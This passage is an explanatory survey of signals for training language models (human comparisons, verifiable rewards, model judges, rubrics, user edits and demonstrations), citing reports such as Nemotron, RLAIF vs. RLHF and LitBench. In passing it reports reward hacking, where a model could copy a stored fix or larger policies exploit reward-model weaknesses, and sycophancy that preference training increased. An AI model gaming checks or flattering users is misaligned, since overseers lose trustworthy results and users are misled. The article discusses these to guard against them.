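Most of the experiments with critiques and debate studied how help affected judges, without training a model on the resulting judgements. Saunders and colleagues did not train a summariser on the helped judgements, and Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained models to debate by reinforcement learning, but without human judges. CriticGPT is a partial exception. The contractors who compared its critiques could see a description of the planted bug, which made them agree more often, and OpenAI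 trained the critic on their choices. Versions trained without planted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

McAleese's team would have liked to train two models to write code, one on ordinary choices and one on choices made with critiques, and see which wrote better programs. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They note that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human biases but adds new ones shared by every annotator, because a reward model would learn those. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

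## When does another training signal do better than human comparisons?

Instead of helping people choose between answers, developers can train on a different signal. The main options differ in what somebody has to supply, what each extra judgement costs and how far the signal can take a model:

| Signal | What somebody supplies | Cost of each extra judgement | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | A choice between two answers | From seconds to over an hour of a person's time | What the judge can tell apart |
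| Verifiable reward | A checking program or a known answer | Computing time | Results that a program can check |
| Comparison by a model | Instructions for the model | Computing time | What that model can tell apart |
| Rubric | Written criteria for each request | Computing time | Qualities that fit into a list |
| Edit | A better version of the answer | Time to judge and rewrite | The editor's skill |
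| User's reply or vote | Ordinary use of the product | Almost nothing | Noise and users' mistakes |
| Demonstration | A complete good answer | Time to write it | The author's skill |

### Answers that a program can check

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a typical verifiable reward. NVIDIA used 2,847 training problems from past programming olympiads. For each problem, the model writes a C++ program, and software compiles it and runs tests made for that problem. The reward is 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less.

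The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the program. A solution too intricate for any annotator to follow still gets a reward of 1 if it passes the tests, and a wrong solution gets no reward, however confidently the model explains it. With thorough tests, training on this signal can therefore make a model a better programmer than any available judge.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on an earlier NVIDIA model, gives scores before and after a stage of this training:

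| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 55.7 | 82.7 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 14.3 | 31.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 34.5 | 44.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming contests) | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 85.1 | 84.5 |

The model improved most on tasks that take many steps, and hardly at all on contest problems, where it was already strong. The training stage also covered chat and safety, which no program can fully check. The table doesn't include a model trained on human comparisons for the same tasks, so it shows that the training worked, but not that it worked better than human comparisons would have.

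A pass-or-fail check provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same result. NVIDIA's algorithm samples 16 answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model therefore learns little from problems that it almost never or almost always solves. For a specialised programming model, NVIDIA dropped every problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts. Training on the roughly 3,500 remaining problems raised its LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points.

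Models can also pass a check without doing the work. In NVIDIA's software engineering tasks, the model has to repair a program so that it passes hidden tests. The accepted repair might be in the project's stored history, where the model could copy it, so NVIDIA deleted all later versions and blocked the commands that could download them.

A language model, rather than a program, sometimes checks the answers to "verifiable" questions. For mathematics and science questions, Nemotron 3.5 Super's developers had another language model judge whether an answer was correct. Checking correctness is much easier than judging an essay, but the judge can still be wrong.

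Experts can build tasks instead of comparing answers. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on such tasks raised the pass rate on the human resources part of an office automation test from 10% to 33%. On the customer support part, the pass rate rose from 20% to 25%, which was within the margin of error.

### When a model makes the comparisons

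Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the pairs of answers but has a language model choose between them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) is the standard comparison of this method with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers, at Google, gave their largest PaLM 2 model a text, two answers and instructions, then recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". Because models can favour whichever answer comes first, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. The reward model learned from these averaged probabilities, which could be 60% to 40%, for example, rather than from a plain choice of one answer.

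The team trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model on each kind of label, and people judged the results:

| Measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over the fine-tuned starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over the starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, neither had a significant advantage on summaries or helpful dialogue. Both beat the Reddit posters' own summaries about 80% of the time. A model can therefore do better than its human-written examples even when no person makes the training comparisons.

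Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two gave no improvement over human labels alone. The labelling model was much larger than the policy, which isn't possible for a developer training the largest model available. When the labelling model was instead the same size as the policy, the trained policy's summaries still beat the starting model's 68% of the time.

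Summaries and polite conversation are tasks that language models judge fairly well. Later experiments on instructions and creative writing give less even results.

### Writing the criteria down first

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, used rubrics to train models without any human preferences. Before training, GPT-5 wrote weighted criteria for each of about 13,000 requests. Another model turned explicit limits, such as a maximum length or a required phrase, into small checking programs. During training, a third model marked each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and also gave the whole answer a score out of ten. For a request with explicit limits,

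reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α sets the weight of the overall impression. Suppose a user wants a letter to a landlord, under 200 words, that mentions the date of the lease. The letter describes the fault clearly (weight 3, met), is vague about the remedy (weight 2, partly met) and is rude (weight 1, not met). Its rubric score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 0.67. If it passes one of the two code checks and gets 7 out of 10 for overall impression, the reward with α = 1 is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.62.

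Weng's team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several different rewards, keeping the requests and the amount of training fixed. One reward came from an existing Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which had learned from pairwise preferences. IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and WritingBench tests its writing:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
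| Reward model trained on preferences | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The reward model trained on preferences didn't improve instruction following, but on writing it came within a point of the full method. A language model's overall score out of ten improved instruction following but did worse on writing. Preferences apparently contained information about good writing that the single score missed, and a detailed rubric recovered most of it. However, GPT-4.1 graded the writing, so the last column shows a language model's judgment of quality. The scoring model was also larger than the reward model it was compared with.

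People then compared answers from before and after the full training, without knowing which were which. In 150 pairs, the majority of three annotators preferred the trained model's answer 50.7% of the time and the original model's 8.7% of the time, with 40.7% ties. Four language models judging the same pairs called fewer ties, with 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses for the trained model. The annotators were not experts, and they compared the trained model only with the original, so the results confirm that training with rubrics helped but don't show that it works better than training on human comparisons.

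Developers can also use comparisons to improve the rubrics. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both when the resulting scores rank two answers as people did.

### Judging stories

Creative writing is a harder test for a model judge, because there is no correct answer and a good story may break any rule in a rubric. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. They dropped pairs with similar vote counts, and kept only those in which the preferred story was newer, since older stories have had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the preferred story had been longer in 65% of pairs.

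Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge tested, picked the more popular story 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs of stories reached 78%, although the best had only 8 billion parameters. Having a trained judge reason in writing before it chose lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The trained models had learned from the same forum that supplied the test, so part of their advantage may be specific to its users' tastes. In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories, and the reward model selected the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, a small advantage given that the two stories were the extremes of such a large set. Newer models may also judge stories better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025.

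A less accurate judge can be better value if its labels are cheap enough. In the earlier calculation, a label that is right 84% of the time carries about 0.36 bits, and one that is right 73% of the time carries about 0.16 bits. If the less accurate label costs a tenth as much, the same money buys more than four times as much information. This holds only if the judging model's mistakes are random. If it always favors tidy endings, collecting ten times as many labels will reinforce that bias.

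### Edits and replies from users

An edit shows which part of an answer was weak and what would be better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's reward model, described earlier, learned from professional writers' edits. Using it to choose among rewrites helped about three times as much as imitating the editors. Fein and colleagues consider such edits well suited to improving style but not to judging whole stories. An editor can fix a cliché far more easily than a plot that doesn't develop.

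Another possible advantage of edited pairs is that the two answers differ in only one place, so a judge has little else to base its choice on. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model insert one small error into a good answer, such as swapping a cause and its effect. A strong model judge that compared the two versions picked the original 97–99% of the time.

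The same judge did much worse when answers differed in many ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations in which the user had complained about an answer, and had two models revise the answer with and without seeing the complaint. Another model's verdicts determined whether each revision fixed the problem:

| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the fixed answer |
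|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback solved the problem and the other revision did not. The judge should have picked the revision that solved the problem every time, but it often chose the other or called a tie. Further analysis indicated that feedback led to more substantive changes, while the judge was biased towards stylistic ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users supply information the models lack. If so, a developer who trains only on a model's choices will miss that information.

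The measure of whether an answer was fixed is weak for the real conversations. Human checks agreed with it at only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 for the artificial errors, where the judge picked the fixed answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The failure is therefore real but probably less severe than the table suggests. The team also trained no models, so we don't yet know whether a policy would learn more from users' replies than from other signals.

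Feedback of this kind identifies what went wrong, which a vote does not. The smaller model fixed 49% of artificial errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. Even detailed replies need filtering, and the researchers' filter kept only about half, because many users were adding a personal request, such as a vegan version of a recipe, rather than pointing out a fault. Users can also sincerely approve of flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

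### Better examples to copy

Demonstrations are the most direct signal when a person or another model already does the task better. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA fine-tuned a specialised reasoning model on 40 billion tokens, mostly solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model. It filtered many of the solutions for correctness, then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. On Apex Shortlist, a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 68.9 to 85.4, just below DeepSeek's 85.5. On IMOAnswerBench it rose from 84.5 to 92.5, above DeepSeek's 88.0. The reinforcement learning may account for part of both rises.

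Demonstrations can show a model reasoning that it rarely writes itself, which judgements of its own answers cannot do. In NVIDIA's next step, the main model wrote its own answers, and training made each token more likely if the specialised model rated it highly. This closed 86% of the gap between the two models on office tasks from GDPval, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA attributes the smaller gain to the main model rarely writing the kind of reasoning those questions need, which left the specialised model little to reward. Human comparisons of the model's own answers would have the same problem.

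A short round of demonstrations beforehand raised the final score on the office tasks from 35.3 to 46.7, but the score on Humanity's Last Exam only rose from 26.3 to 26.7. A few examples could apparently teach a way of working, but not the reasoning skills that the specialised model had learned from a much larger collection.

A developer with the strongest model has no better model to copy. People may still supply better examples in some fields, as celebrated novelists did for fiction with their books.

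### What developers use now

Recent open models are trained on several signals, and NVIDIA's still rely on human comparisons for conversation. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its judgment instead of returning only a score. The training data combined Wang and colleagues' human comparisons, selected votes from Chatbot Arena, and some synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data, and its generative reward model compared every pair of answers sampled for a request.

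Human choices also influence other stages of training. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used a generative reward model to select the best of several answers from another company's model, then used the winners as demonstrations. When it trained a specialist model to follow instructions and avoid false claims, it mixed in preference training to keep answers helpful and prevent the model from overfitting to the checks. It also found that larger policies were better at exploiting the reward model's weaknesses, so it built a larger reward model.

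The newest of these models, Nemotron 3.5 Super, was trained on both automatic checks and learned preferences, with each request sent to the appropriate scorer. A separate version, specialised in conversation, learned mainly from preferences. NVIDIA says this training included "newly collected preference data", which could mean choices made by people or by models.

The Allen Institute for AI has gone further in replacing human judges. *Olmo 3* (2025) combines pairs chosen by a GPT model with delta-learning pairs, in which a larger model's answer is assumed to be better than a smaller one's. Each source improved different abilities. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 artificial conversations, but no human choices. It also finds that sycophantic agreement, which people often blame on human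 judges, more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter model after training on these pairs.

Companies also use comparisons to measure finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model won 66% of 527 comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro on writing reports in Chinese, and lost 31%.

Companies publish much less about the leading commercial models. OpenAI's account of its several rewards and Lambert's remark that laboratories guard their human preference data, both mentioned earlier, suggest that these companies still value people's judgements. Neither source gives the number of comparisons people make for a current model, or how much those comparisons affect the result relative to automatic checks and model judges. We can't infer this from the open projects, because a company with more money and its own users may train its models differently.

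### Choosing a signal for a task

Developers should train on an automatic check when a reliable one exists, as it does for programs with thorough tests and mathematics problems with known answers. The model has to succeed at least occasionally to learn from the check, so a task it always fails needs demonstrations or easier versions of the same problem first. Developers also have to look for ways the model could pass the check without doing the work. Human comparisons remain useful for qualities the check doesn't measure, such as whether a correct program is readable.

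The quality of jokes, stories, tone and ordinary advice is a matter of opinion that no check captures, so the people whose opinion matters should make at least some of the comparisons. A model judge can then label far more pairs cheaply, as long as developers keep testing it against new human choices and look at where the two disagree as well as how often. Rubrics suit the parts of a request that someone can state beforehand. If excellent examples already exist, fine-tuning on them may improve the model more than training it on comparisons between mediocre answers.

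The hardest tasks, such as writing a ten-year business strategy or a long argument in a field that nobody available understands, have neither a check nor a competent judge. Switching to a model judge or a rubric doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and either may be just as mistaken as an unqualified annotator. Developers can check individual claims, give judges evidence they can verify, or wait for real outcomes if they arrive soon enough to be useful. Until one of these is possible, developers should assume that training on preferences will mainly make answers more convincing.
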